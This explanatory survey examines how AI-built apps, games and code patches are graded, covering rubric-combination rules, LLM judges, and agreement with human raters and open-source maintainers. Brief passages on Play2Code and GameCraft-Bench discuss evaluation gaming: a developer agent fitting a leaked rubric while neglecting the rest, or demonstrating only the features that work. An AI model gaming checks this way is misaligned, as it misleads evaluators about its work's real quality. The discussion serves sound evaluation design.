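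Vals AI doesn't name the model that operates the browser or the one that reviews its failures. It also doesn't report how often the new system agrees with people, and the 86.4% agreement rate from March applies only to the old system. Five of the top ten models are Claude models, so it matters whether another Claude model is grading them.

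## JoyFrontBench: combining many small verdicts into one decision

Vibe Code Bench's original 90% rule could let a missing feature through, while under its current rule one uncaught mistake by the judge can fail a workflow that works. In *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try a compromise by deciding in advance which criteria are essential for each app. Their benchmark comes from the Chinese online retailer JD.com and appeared in November 2026. Five recent coding models averaged a task score of 87.7% on it, but only 51.5% of their apps met the standard for acceptance.

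### Which criteria an app must meet

JoyFrontBench contains 100 problems based on requests from interviews with more than 30 developers and data analysts at JD.com. For each problem, the developer agent builds a front-end application, which runs entirely in the browser, so the agent invents any data it needs. The problems contain 764 tasks and 2,596 criteria. Most tasks consist of pass-or-fail criteria, while a few compare the app's appearance with that of a reference app.

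Before any agent built an app for grading, the researchers wrote down the steps a user takes to reach the main goal. A criterion is mandatory if it checks that one of these steps works or gives the correct result, for example that an edit is still there after a reload. A task with at least one mandatory criterion is a core task. Setting the list in advance keeps graders from deciding what is essential after seeing which parts of an app are broken.

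The decision follows from three formulas:

Aₜ = (criteria passed in task t) / (all criteria in task t)

Pₜ = 1 if Aₜ ≥ 0.8 and every mandatory criterion in task t passes, otherwise 0

S = B × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

A core task passes if at least 80% of its criteria pass, including all the mandatory ones. B is 1 if the app builds and runs, and k is the number of core tasks. S is a product, so a single zero makes it zero, and the app passes only if it runs and every core task passes. The task score is less strict because it averages the results of all tasks, including the comparisons of appearance.

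Researchers in educational measurement call averaging "compensatory", because a strength can make up for a weakness, and call a rule that requires every criterion to be met "conjunctive" (McBee, Peters and Waterman, *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*). JoyFrontBench is compensatory only within a core task, and only for criteria that aren't mandatory.

Even this tolerance rarely applies. A program passes a task with four criteria only if it meets all four, because meeting three scores 75%, which is below the threshold. On the 30 public problems, which the researchers used to choose the threshold, 86.6% of core tasks require every criterion. In those tasks, which criteria are mandatory doesn't affect the verdict.

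Two rejected apps show how the rule works. One is a personal finance dashboard with a task score of 90.5%. When the user tries to transfer −5 dollars, the app drops the minus sign and asks for confirmation of a $5 transfer. A valid transfer also fails to change the budget view. These faults cost two tasks a third of their points each, but both involve mandatory criteria, so the app fails. (The budget fault is more debatable than the other, since many people wouldn't count a transfer as spending.)

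The other app is an animation of an octopus playing the drums. It meets all six mandatory criteria, but its arms don't taper and the drums don't move when the sticks hit them. Two core tasks therefore score 75% and 50%, and the app fails. Of the rejected apps on the public problems, 28.6% failed in the same way, meeting every mandatory criterion but scoring below 80% on at least one core task. Lowering the threshold to 75% would have raised the average success rate on these problems from 50.9% to 58.2%.

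### A judge, an auditor and a scorer

JoyFrontBench divides the grading into three jobs:

1. The judge, GPT-5.5, uses the app in a browser and marks each criterion. It must attach a reason and evidence, such as a screenshot or a record of the app's data.
2. The auditor, an ordinary program, checks that no criterion is missing and that the evidence exists and is of a permitted type. A claim about behaviour, for example, needs evidence from running the app. The judge gets up to three rounds to fix any gaps, and a criterion that still lacks valid evidence scores zero.
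3. The scorer, also an ordinary program, applies the formulas.

The auditor can catch a verdict without evidence, but it can't catch a judge that misreads a screenshot, because it doesn't check whether the evidence supports the verdict. The fixed formulas also don't guarantee a stable result. *ProductWebBench* (2026) notes that its own model-free pass rule always gives the same answer for the same evidence, but that the browser may capture different evidence on another run because pages and fonts load at different speeds.

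### High task scores, fewer accepted apps

Each model attempted the 70 test problems three times, using the agent software OpenHands. The last three columns show the share of problems on which all, some or none of the three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Task score | App success | All succeed | Mixed | None succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.6% | 57.6% | 38.6% | 37.1% | 24.3% |
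| Kimi K3 | 89.0% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 65.7% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 37.1% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.8% | 47.6% | 21.4% | 51.4% | 27.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.6% | 40.0% | 14.3% | 51.4% | 34.3% |
| Mean | 87.7% | 51.5% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 24.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest task score but comes third on app success, where Qwen3.8 Max leads. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on tasks came mostly from visual quality, where it scored 83% and Qwen3.8 Max scored 74%, but comparisons of appearance don't count toward acceptance. The two models' app success differs by only four of 210 attempts, which is weak evidence that Qwen3.8 Max is better. Replacing OpenHands with another agent program, OpenCode, had a much larger effect and moved GLM-5.3 from last place to second.

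On average, 48.6% of problems had mixed outcomes. If every problem were equally hard, with a 51.5% chance of success on each attempt, about 75% would be mixed, so some problems are consistently easier than others. But the result of a single request still depends a good deal on luck, especially with Kimi K3. Each attempt had a new app and a new grading, so either could have caused the mixed outcomes. In Vibe Code Bench, rebuilding the app caused most of the variation.

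### Agreement on criteria, but not on apps

Two people independently labelled 726 criteria from the public problems, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the final labels on 83.5% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.65. It also matched 13 of 15 appearance comparisons (86.7%). Qiao and colleagues don't report how often the two people agreed with each other, so it is unclear how close the judge came to human performance.

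JoyFrontBench also didn't measure agreement on whether whole apps should pass, which it acknowledges is an open task. This is a serious gap, since app success determines the ranking. Agreement on individual criteria is a poor substitute because, under the acceptance rule, one wrong verdict can make the decision about the whole app wrong.

The apps in this study were probably weaker than those on the leaderboard. The published agreement and kappa imply that the judge passed no more than about 72% of the criteria, well below the average task score of 87% on the same problems. Those figures and the judge's average score error also suggest that it wrongly failed at least one in ten of the criteria that people passed. That rate must be lower for the best apps, because they lost only about 10 points in total to real faults and judging mistakes combined.

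### How small mistakes add up

Suppose an app truly meets all ten of its criteria, and the judge wrongly fails each one with probability 5%, independently of the others. A rule that requires all ten accepts the app with probability

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

A rule that requires nine of ten also accepts it after a single mistake, which can happen in ten ways:

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.91

A judge that is right 95% of the time therefore rejects four in ten sound apps under the stricter rule. But that rule catches faults much better. The next table assumes that the judge also wrongly passes 5% of broken criteria, and adds a rule like JoyFrontBench's, with three mandatory criteria and a threshold of eight out of ten.

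| Chance of accepting an app with | Nine of ten | All ten | Eight of ten, including three mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 91% | 60% | 85% |
| One minor fault | 65% | 3% | 83% |
| One fault in a mandatory criterion | 65% | 3% | 4% |

Marking some criteria as mandatory is clearly worthwhile here, because the combined rule catches serious faults almost as reliably as the strictest rule and accepts far more sound apps. But JoyFrontBench benefits little, because most of its core tasks have too few criteria to allow any failure. An app with four core tasks of three criteria each needs 12 passes out of 12, and a sound app would get all 12 only 54% of the time. Some of the gap between 87.7% and 51.5% may therefore come from the judge failing criteria that were met, although false passes have the opposite effect.

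### When the mistakes are connected

Real mistakes are often not independent. If the judge can't find the login button, it may fail every criterion that requires an account. In the next table, the judge still wrongly fails each criterion 5% of the time, but its mistakes come in groups.

| Mistakes occur | Sound apps accepted, nine of ten | Sound apps accepted, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 91% | 60% |
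| In pairs | 77% | 77% |
| In fives | 90% | 90% |
| All ten together | 95% | 95% |

When mistakes are grouped, they affect fewer apps, so the strict rule accepts more sound apps. The lenient rule can accept fewer, since it tolerates one mistake in an app but not two. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check agents' work, found extreme grouping, with between 88% and 96% of false fails coming from programs that rejected everything on their task.

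The judge can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose it misunderstands one criterion in 20 and fails every app on it. Among problems with ten criteria, the strict rule would always accept sound apps for the roughly 60% that contain no misunderstood criterion and always reject sound apps for the other 40%. The average acceptance rate is the same as with independent mistakes, but repeating the grading no longer helps. With independent mistakes, a majority of three votes on each criterion would raise acceptance from 60% to 93%.

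In practice, judges make both kinds of mistake. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, most of the gain from repeated votes came within three to five votes. Using different models might remove some of the consistent errors, since the errors of three leading models on coding tasks overlapped by only 20.6% on average. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that one specialised judge had confidently got wrong, on material such as essays. They repeated its mistakes in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. A panel of different models is therefore worth testing for software, but its members may misread a criterion in the same way.

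### Other ways to combine verdicts

The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the judge. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up citations, changing only this rule altered the false-alarm rate about 15-fold. Other benchmarks for web applications differ in where they are strict.

*WebRISE* (2026) counts a requirement as met only if all its checks pass, and the score is the share of requirements met. For a shopping cart, it might check that unticking the only item sets the total to zero and disables the checkout button. With about 12 requirements per task, missing one lowers the score by roughly eight points instead of failing the whole app. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 66.3%. In a test with 25 faults planted in working pages, WebRISE's method detected 16, while a method that checked the results of single actions detected one or eight, depending on how it counted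 partial successes.

*WebRISE* reports that its judge agreed with people on 84% of pass-or-fail verdicts, with a kappa of 0.74. These figures are incompatible, because 84% agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts can't give a kappa above about 0.70. The kappa may come from a different set of labels, so the 84% is safer to use.

*LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criteria for every app built from a request but writes new checks for each app. To test whether an interface responds well, for example, the judge lists the buttons on the page and writes a check for each. This suits open-ended tasks because the judge only checks buttons that the developer included. If any check fails, the app loses all the points for that criterion, so an app with more buttons has more chances to fail. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of checks, an app with five working buttons would pass 77% of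 the time and one with 20 only 36%.

The majority verdict from three runs of JoyFrontBench's interface judge matched the majority verdict of three people 85.7% of the time. Total scores were much less stable. On a 90-point scale, the standard deviation for each request averaged 23.8 points with single gradings and 17.6 with repeated ones. The all-or-nothing rule probably contributes, since a different result on one check can remove a whole block of points.

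Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoderBench*, let a high score on any quality make up for a low score on another. They measure 24 qualities, from working functions to code comments, and express each as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The overall score is a weighted sum of these z-scores. The weights come from 141 people at a partner company, who ranked nine groups of qualities by importance. Each group earned eight points for a first place, seven for a second and so on down to zero for a ninth.

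This method records the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Even a group of criteria that everyone ranked first would get only 22% of the weight. Working functions, the top group, got 13.8%, and maintainability got 9.6%, so tidy code can offset features that don't work. Preferences also varied by occupation, with designers giving visual quality 20.8% and testers 7.4%, though only two designers took part. The overall score can show which generator better fits the average preference, but not whether a particular app is usable.

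A softer rule would reduce the credit for a criterion according to how doubtful its prerequisites are. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, multiply the judge's confidence in a criterion by

q + (1 − q)λ

for each prerequisite, where q is the confidence that the prerequisite holds and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. Suppose the judge is 90% confident that a budget view updates after a transfer, but only 60% confident that the transfer works. With λ at 0.2, the budget criterion earns 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.61. A strict rule would give it either full credit or none, depending on a verdict about the transfer that is close to a coin toss.

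Lv and colleagues used such scores to train a small language model on medical, legal and writing tasks. The model averaged 72.6 with the softer rule, 66.4 with a plain weighted sum and 64.0 when a failed prerequisite cancelled all credit. They attribute the strict version's lower score to noisy judges. Their results concern training on texts, so they don't show that the softer rule would lead to better decisions about apps. A buyer also has to accept or reject an app, so even the softer score would need a threshold.

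## Generated games: judging by playing

A rule for combining verdicts works only if the verdicts are sound, and sound verdicts are hard to get for games. An agent that tests an ordinary app by clicking, as AppEvalPilot does, can reach most features in a few steps. In a game, the agent may have to win every earlier level before it can check that the last one ends properly.

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare model judges' assessments of games with people's. Reported agreement ranges from a correlation of 0.56 to a kappa of 0.93, but the people's task varied between studies. In some they played the games themselves, in others they graded the same evidence as the judge, and in one they answered partly different questions from the judge.

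### Why games are a hard case

A game can start and draw its opening screen but have enemies that never move, or never register a win. *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write small classic games such as Snake and Tetris. Of 630 programs, 387 passed all six checks for starting, running and closing normally, but 87 of those scored below 60 out of 100 for following their specification.

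These faults appear only in play, so the judge's skill affects the verdict. If an agent keeps falling into the same pit, the pit may be too wide to jump, or the agent may be pressing the key too late. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three agents and three people play 118 levels from 20 games. With ten attempts at each level, the people cleared 92% of the levels and the agents 68% to 76%. The difference was largest in platform games, which need well-timed jumps. People cleared 87% of those levels and agents 55% to 66%. The researchers left shooters and other action games out of this test because a model takes time to respond to what it sees.

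One remedy is to skip most of the playing. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) turns each rule of a game into a starting state, a short series of actions and an expected result. To test a boss fight, the system reads the game's code and edits the running game to place the player in the arena with the boss. It then makes a few moves and checks the outcome. On a set of 100 games, it achieved up to 92.2% accuracy against human judgments, compared with 58.8% for an agent that had to play its way to each feature.

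The method can miss faults that stop a player from reaching the part being tested. A boss fight can work perfectly in a game where the door to the arena never opens, so the tests must cover the route as well as the fight. The system also needs the game's source code and a way to change the game's state while it runs. Jia and colleagues tried it only on games built with web technology.

Fun is a different problem because no list of requirements defines it. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares people's and models' ratings of how fun 121 games are. People's ratings varied, and for some games they split into two groups, so an average would describe few players. More sophisticated models did not consistently match the human ratings better.

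Even rough grades of quality are hard to agree on. In *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays browser games and labels each one excellent, usable or unusable. The agent broadly agreed with human reviewers on whether a game was usable, but much less on the exact label.

### PlaytestArena: people and the judge play separately

PlaytestArena, which Huang and colleagues released in May 2026, contains 200 requests for browser games in eight genres. Human experts wrote a rubric for each request, with 7.7 criteria on average. Each criterion has to describe something a player can observe without reading the code. Under the guidelines, experts could write "the spawn rate increases each wave" but not "the difficulty curve feels right". The judge, an agent running on GPT-5.5, plays the game with mouse and keyboard and marks each criterion as pass or fail. The game's score is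 the share of criteria it passes.

Three people with gaming experience graded games for all 200 requests, using the same rubrics. They played each game with the same ten-minute limit as the judge and did not see the judge's verdicts or its play.

| | Judge and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on criteria | 87.9% | 91.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Spearman correlation of game scores | 0.89 | 0.92 |
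| Pearson correlation of game scores | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The judge came close to human performance on every measure, which is strong evidence because it had to work out how to get through the games by itself. The concrete rubrics helped both the judge and people.

The kappas are closer together than the raw figures because the human verdicts were more lopsided than the judge's. If the figures pool all the criteria and the three people were about equally strict, the people gave one verdict, either pass or fail, on about 84% of criteria, and the judge gave that same verdict on about 71%. This 13-point gap is about as large as their total disagreement, so nearly all the disagreements would run in one direction. The published figures don't show whether the judge was too harsh or too lenient, and either bias would barely affect a correlation.

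Huang and colleagues also inspected 50 recordings of an agent's play to see whether the agent or the game was at fault. In 46 of them, the agent understood the goal, used the controls sensibly and reached valid states of the game. The agent was clearly at fault in one case, where it overlooked a small, faint button and concluded that the game couldn't start. In a platform game, it tried reasonable ways to make a jump but couldn't tell whether the game allowed too little time or its own reactions were too slow. The judge may be less reliable in games that demand quick reactions, but Huang and colleagues don't report agreement by genre.

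### Why the judge doesn't help build the games

The same study includes Play2Code, a system that improves games by playing them. One agent writes a game, and a second, the playtester, plays it, describes what happened and suggests fixes. They repeat this for up to five rounds. The playtester never sees the rubric, and a separate agent, the GPT-5.5 judge, grades the finished game.

If the playtester had the rubric, its suggestions would reveal the criteria to the developer. The developer could then satisfy those eight or so criteria and neglect everything else, and the score would no longer be much evidence of how good the rest of the game is.

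In these experiments, the same model wrote and tested each game. If the playtester also set the score, it would be grading its own work, and it could miss the same mistakes in testing that it missed in writing. Playtesters also differed in what they noticed. GPT-5.4 mostly reported broken functions and controls, while nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about appearance.

The results suggest that the playtester would have judged the games leniently. It could end the process early by reporting with high confidence that it had completed the game or reached an ending, and 93.5% of tasks stopped before the fifth round. Yet the separate judge passed only 66.8% of the criteria on average. Playing still helped a great deal, since a system that built and ran its games without playing them scored 52.2%.

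Separating the playtester from the judge doesn't remove weaknesses that the two agents share. If both struggle with fast jumps, the playtester may ask for an easier game and the judge may reward it, much as AUI-Gym's redesigns suited the agent that used them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as replacement judges, ranked the three ways of building games in the same order, but they are also playing agents and may share those weaknesses. In a test on 50 of the tasks, human playtesters' feedback led to better final games than the agent's did, even by the GPT-5.5 judge's scores.

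### GameCraft-Bench: the developer demonstrates the game

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) avoids the problem of a weak player by having the developer agent show how its game works. The benchmark has 140 tasks in Godot, a widely used game engine. The agent submits each game with recordings of timed key presses and mouse movements. The benchmark replays these inputs in the game and captures two frames a second, and a GPT-5.5 judge grades the frames against a hidden rubric.

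A developer has an incentive to demonstrate only the parts that work. The score also depends on the demonstration. Five games by the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro launched and might have been playable, but they scored zero because the agent had submitted no recordings.

Luo and colleagues ran the judge ten times on the same evidence from two types of game. They reported standard deviations of only 0.4 to 0.5 points out of 100 for the average scores. Because the judge saw the same frames each time, this test doesn't measure how much scores would vary if the games were played again, and it can't detect a consistent bias.

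To check the judge, the researchers compared its grades with those people gave to the same replays of games generated by Kimi-K2.6. The published averages imply that this check covered 13 games.

| Category | Weight in the score | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Core mechanics | 15% | +1.9 |
| Depth of content | 35% | +5.4 |
| Functional visuals | 15% | −5.9 |
| Art and presentation | 35% | +5.8 |
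| Overall | 100% | +3.3 |

The judge was lenient about how much the games contained and how polished they looked, but strict about functional visuals, meaning whether the screen gave players the information they needed. The two lenient categories carry 70% of the weight, so they raise the total by 3.9 points, while the strict one lowers it by only 0.9.

The overall gap of 3.3 points is modest, but the human average was only 22.7. All the games came from one model, so the check can't show whether the gap is the same for every model. This matters because GPT-5.5 is both the judge and a competitor, two points behind the leader.

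### GameAnything: people and the judge use the same evidence

In *GameAnything*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to extend existing games, such as Minecraft, with ideas from texts, pictures or films. Their benchmark, from November 2026, replays a demonstration by the developer, then has an independent agent explore the game for up to 40 actions. A judge uses the evidence from both to score each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.

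Two people graded 40 submissions using the same rubrics and gameplay evidence as the judge. The judge's overall scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with theirs, and it ranked the six models that produced the submissions in the same order. On individual criteria, the judge and the people gave the same score 71% of the time.

The perfect ranking is less surprising than it sounds, because the human averages ranged from 41.9 to 90.0 and most neighbours in the ranking were more than ten points apart. Only second and third place were close, at 77.6 and 76.3. The judge put them in the right order but scored them 76.3 and 66.3, a gap of ten points instead of about one.

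Sharing the evidence removes disagreement about what happened in the game. Suppose a game meets 100 criteria, but the agent plays too badly to reach 15 of them and the judge marks those as failed. A person who plays well would mark all 15 as met, while a person who sees only the agent's recording would probably mark them as failed too. Suppose also that either person would disagree with the judge on 4 of the other 85 for unrelated reasons.

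| Criteria on which they agree | Person plays separately | Person grades the agent's recording |
|---|---|---|
| 15 that the agent never reached | 0 | 15 |
| 85 that it did reach | 81 | 81 |
| Total | 81 | 96 |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, wrong about 15 working features each time, but in the second column the person makes the same mistake. A study with shared evidence tests only how well the judge interprets what it sees, while a study like PlaytestArena's also tests whether the judge saw enough. PlaytestArena's correlation of 0.89 therefore comes from a harder test than the 0.87 does, though the two figures are close.

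Wu and colleagues also varied the evidence given to the judge while keeping the human scores fixed, which shows how much the judge's assessments depend on that evidence.

| Judge's evidence | Correlation | Average error | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of the game's internal state | 0.74 | 17.3 | −14.1 |
| Screenshots from the replay | 0.85 | 10.7 | −7.3 |
| Both | 0.87 | 9.8 | −4.5 |
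| Both, plus independent play and a final review | 0.87 | 8.8 | −1.4 |

With less evidence, the judge was stricter than people, probably because it treated unseen features as missing. Independent play and the final review removed most of the remaining strictness but did not change the correlation.

The agent explored afresh in each of three complete evaluations of 47 submissions, and the scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.93. Its choice of where to explore therefore had little effect on the scores. However, each evaluation also used the developer's demonstration, which would have kept the evidence similar between runs.

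### AgencyBench: a kappa of 0.93 on mixed tasks

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, January 2026) reports the highest agreement between human and model scores of these studies, with a kappa of 0.93 on 50 tasks scored by four experts. Scripts operate the finished program and save screenshots and recordings. For games and web pages, one model grades the code, another grades the screenshots and recordings, and the final score is the average of the two.

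The figure isn't specific to games. Of the benchmark's 138 tasks, 50 are games, 30 are front-end or back-end development, 29 are other coding tasks, 19 are research and 10 involve using external tools. *AgencyBench* doesn't report which kinds were in the sample of 50. If the mix was the same, only about 18 were games. The paper also omits how well human raters agreed with each other and whether the kappa gives partial credit for near misses on the 0-to-10 scale, such as a 6 and a 7. Partial credit can make a kappa much higher.

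The rubrics also leave little room for disagreement. In one task, the agent builds Gomoku, a game in which players try to place five stones in a row. The board must be 640 pixels wide, give or take four, and the request specifies the names of buttons and functions. A script with no skill at Gomoku can play nine fixed moves and check that the game announces Black as the winner, but only because the request defines the interface so precisely.

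In *AgencyBench*, unlike in PlaytestArena, the developer learns which criteria it failed. If a task scores below 60%, a simulated user lists the failures and asks for a revision. GPT-5.2 reached 60% on 28.1% of tasks with at most one round of feedback and on 53.1% with at most two. These scores measure how well an agent corrects faults it has been told about, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle requirements that nobody had pointed out.

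### Spec2Game: people and judges answer different questions

For the October 2026 benchmark Spec2Game, Cai and colleagues had five annotators assess 585 generated games. The automatic scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the human scores for meeting the specification, but only 0.56 for visual and interactive quality. The annotators and the automatic judges were assessing partly different things, especially when they rated quality.

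| Subject | Human questions | Automatic questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the specification | Five selected requirements | All requirements, with penalties for conflicting additions | 0.78 |
| Appearance | One overall rating | Five fixed criteria | 0.62 |
| Visible feedback during play | Two ratings | All requirements that involve visible changes | 0.48 |
| Choosing a sensible next move from a screenshot | One question | Two questions | 0.54 |

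The last three rows make up the quality score. When Cai and colleagues kept only the automatic question about the next move that people had also answered, the correlation for quality rose from 0.56 to 0.69. One mismatched question therefore caused more than half of the gap between the correlations for quality and specification. The other differences remained, so the judge may assess quality better than 0.69 suggests.

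Missing answers make the comparison less certain. In the main set of 555 games, annotators marked 37% of the questions as impossible to rate. This left 243 games for the specification comparison and 295 for quality. If the unrateable games were also harder for the judge to score, the correlations are too high.

Human raters barely agreed on overall visual quality in the shared games. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several raters and missing answers, was 0.05. As in ICAE-Bench, rater noise limits any judge's correlation, and an alpha this low would imply a ceiling of about √0.05 = 0.22 for a judge compared with one person. But the judge's correlation for appearance was 0.62, on 430 games. The alpha probably understates how much people agree about appearance in general, because it comes from only ten games, which may have looked too similar to rank reliably.

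## Code review by maintainers: how steady the human standard is

The maintainers of an open-source project routinely decide which patches (proposed changes to the code) to merge, and they have to live with the results, so their judgments ought to be steadier than opinions about how a game looks. Several studies have used such judgments to check AI-written code. Reviewers rejected many patches that passed the automated tests, but they also disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their project's past decisions.

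### Would a maintainer merge it?

The research nonprofit METR (2026) recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, three projects that supply tasks for SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether to merge each one or ask for changes. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged.

The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. Hiding the source matters because reviewers treat AI-written code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed how willing people would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones, and 21 were more willing. METR's blinding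 was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognize an old patch or an AI's style.

On average, the models' test pass rate was 34.9 points higher than the rate at which maintainers would merge their patches. Correcting for the maintainers' strictness reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The table below is calculated from these two gaps.

| | Share of all attempts | Share of attempts that pass the tests |
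|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 57.6% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge | 22.7% | 39% |
| Maintainers would merge, corrected | 33.4% | 58% |

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked such patches on 27 tasks, it found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests far more often, but it covered only tasks that OpenAI's model often failed. METR's 27 tasks weren't a random sample either.

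The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The Decoder points out that many rejections were for basic functional errors, so the tests had missed more than bad style. Claude 4 Opus had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

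These models are now well behind the best available. They also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. The results are therefore better evidence about tests and reviewers than about what current agents can do.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR treats 68% as the best score a patch writer could expect and divides the models' merge rates by it. This raises the average model's rate from 22.7% to 33.4%.

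To see what the correction assumes, suppose a share p of the test-passing patches deserves merging. Reviewers accept 68% of the deserving patches and a share a of the others. The merge rate m is then

m = 0.68p + a(1 − p), so p = (m − a) / (0.68 − a)

METR's correction sets a to zero, which assumes reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. With m at 39%, p is 58%. If reviewers also accepted 10% of the bad patches, p would be 51%.

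The correction also assumes that every merged human patch was good enough, and that the maintainers were equally strict with human and AI patches. The projects may have raised their standards since merging the human patches. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, which could have made them more cautious with every patch.

The baseline is based on 47 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 54% to 80%. Even if a were zero, p could be anywhere from 49% to 73%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

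Most of the human patches that the maintainers rejected were probably close to acceptable. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. METR takes this as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective. The corrected gap between tests and maintainers varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect the project, the reviewer or both.

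### What the tests leave out

An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, looked more closely at what was wrong with working code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed the tests, and considered none ready to merge.

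All four patches that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, and one had a functional fault that the tests had missed. The researchers estimated that fixing each patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in two. METR judged the agent's core code functionally identical to the human version, and it passed all 26 tests. But the agent had added unnecessary checks and written its own code to count characters when the project already had a function for this. A maintainer has reason to object, since the project would then have two pieces of code to maintain for the same job.

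Another task shows why a reference patch isn't always the right standard. The agent's function applies an operation to every item in a list and then returns the list, while the human version returns nothing. The request doesn't specify a return value and the tests don't check for one, so both programs are acceptable.

Tests taken from one patch can also require too much. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified task whose original patch fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so a model that follows the description exactly will fail.

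The 2025 study had no baseline of human patches, and its reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects. They might also have rejected some merged human patches, as the maintainers did in 2026.

### Google's study: the same patches, different rubrics

Each patch in METR's 2026 study had only one reviewer, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would agree. Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google measured agreement directly in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025). They studied an AI agent's fixes for bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as a program reading a value before setting it. Three of the researchers each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs, using the bug reports and the accepted fixes. They then marked 52 patches, all of which had passed the tests, as valid or invalid.

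The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters. The calculation starts with the share of rater pairs who agree on each patch. For three raters, this share is 1 if they all agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. The average over all patches, P, replaces raw agreement in the formula for Cohen's kappa. The chance agreement, Pₑ, is the sum of the squares of each verdict's overall share.

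The result was 0.307, according to the published version (2026). If half of the verdicts were "valid", Pₑ would be 0.5 and P would be 0.65. The raters would then have been unanimous on about 48% of the patches, compared with 25% if they had tossed coins.

The rubrics caused much of the disagreement. When raters marked the same patches again with a colleague's rubrics, their new verdicts matched their old ones with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. Two raters using the same rubrics agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84. The three researchers then discussed their differences and wrote shared rubrics. Three new raters using the shared rubrics had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66.

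As with the web annotators in WebDevJudge, better agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate. One illustrative rubric requires the programmer to set a variable's starting value where the code defines the variable. Setting it in every constructor, the code that runs when the program creates an object, would also fix the bug, but two raters who followed the rubric would agree to reject that fix.

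### How Google's judge performed

For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug, engineers edited it, and Gemini then used it to judge the patches. The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting material. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary demands, and in ten they removed requirements that fitted the accepted fix too closely.

Three human raters used the edited rubrics to assess 115 patches for 48 bugs and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. All 115 patches had passed the tests, but the raters rejected 71 of them. The next table shows how well the judge matched the consensus, with precision and recall given for valid patches.

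| What the judge received | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted fix, no rubric | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Draft rubric | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Edited rubric | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Editing the rubric mainly raised recall, because the judge rejected fewer valid patches that differed from the accepted fix. With the edited rubric, it wrongly failed only three patches but still wrongly passed 22, so it is more useful for discarding bad patches than for approving good ones.

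The human raters were unanimous on 81 patches before their discussion and disagreed on 34. The published figures imply that the judge was correct on 71 of the unanimous patches but only 19 of the disputed ones. Shi, Wei and colleagues conclude that many of the judge's mistakes were on patches that people also found difficult. But the raters rejected most of the disputed patches after discussion, so a judge that rejected all 34 would have been correct on 25.

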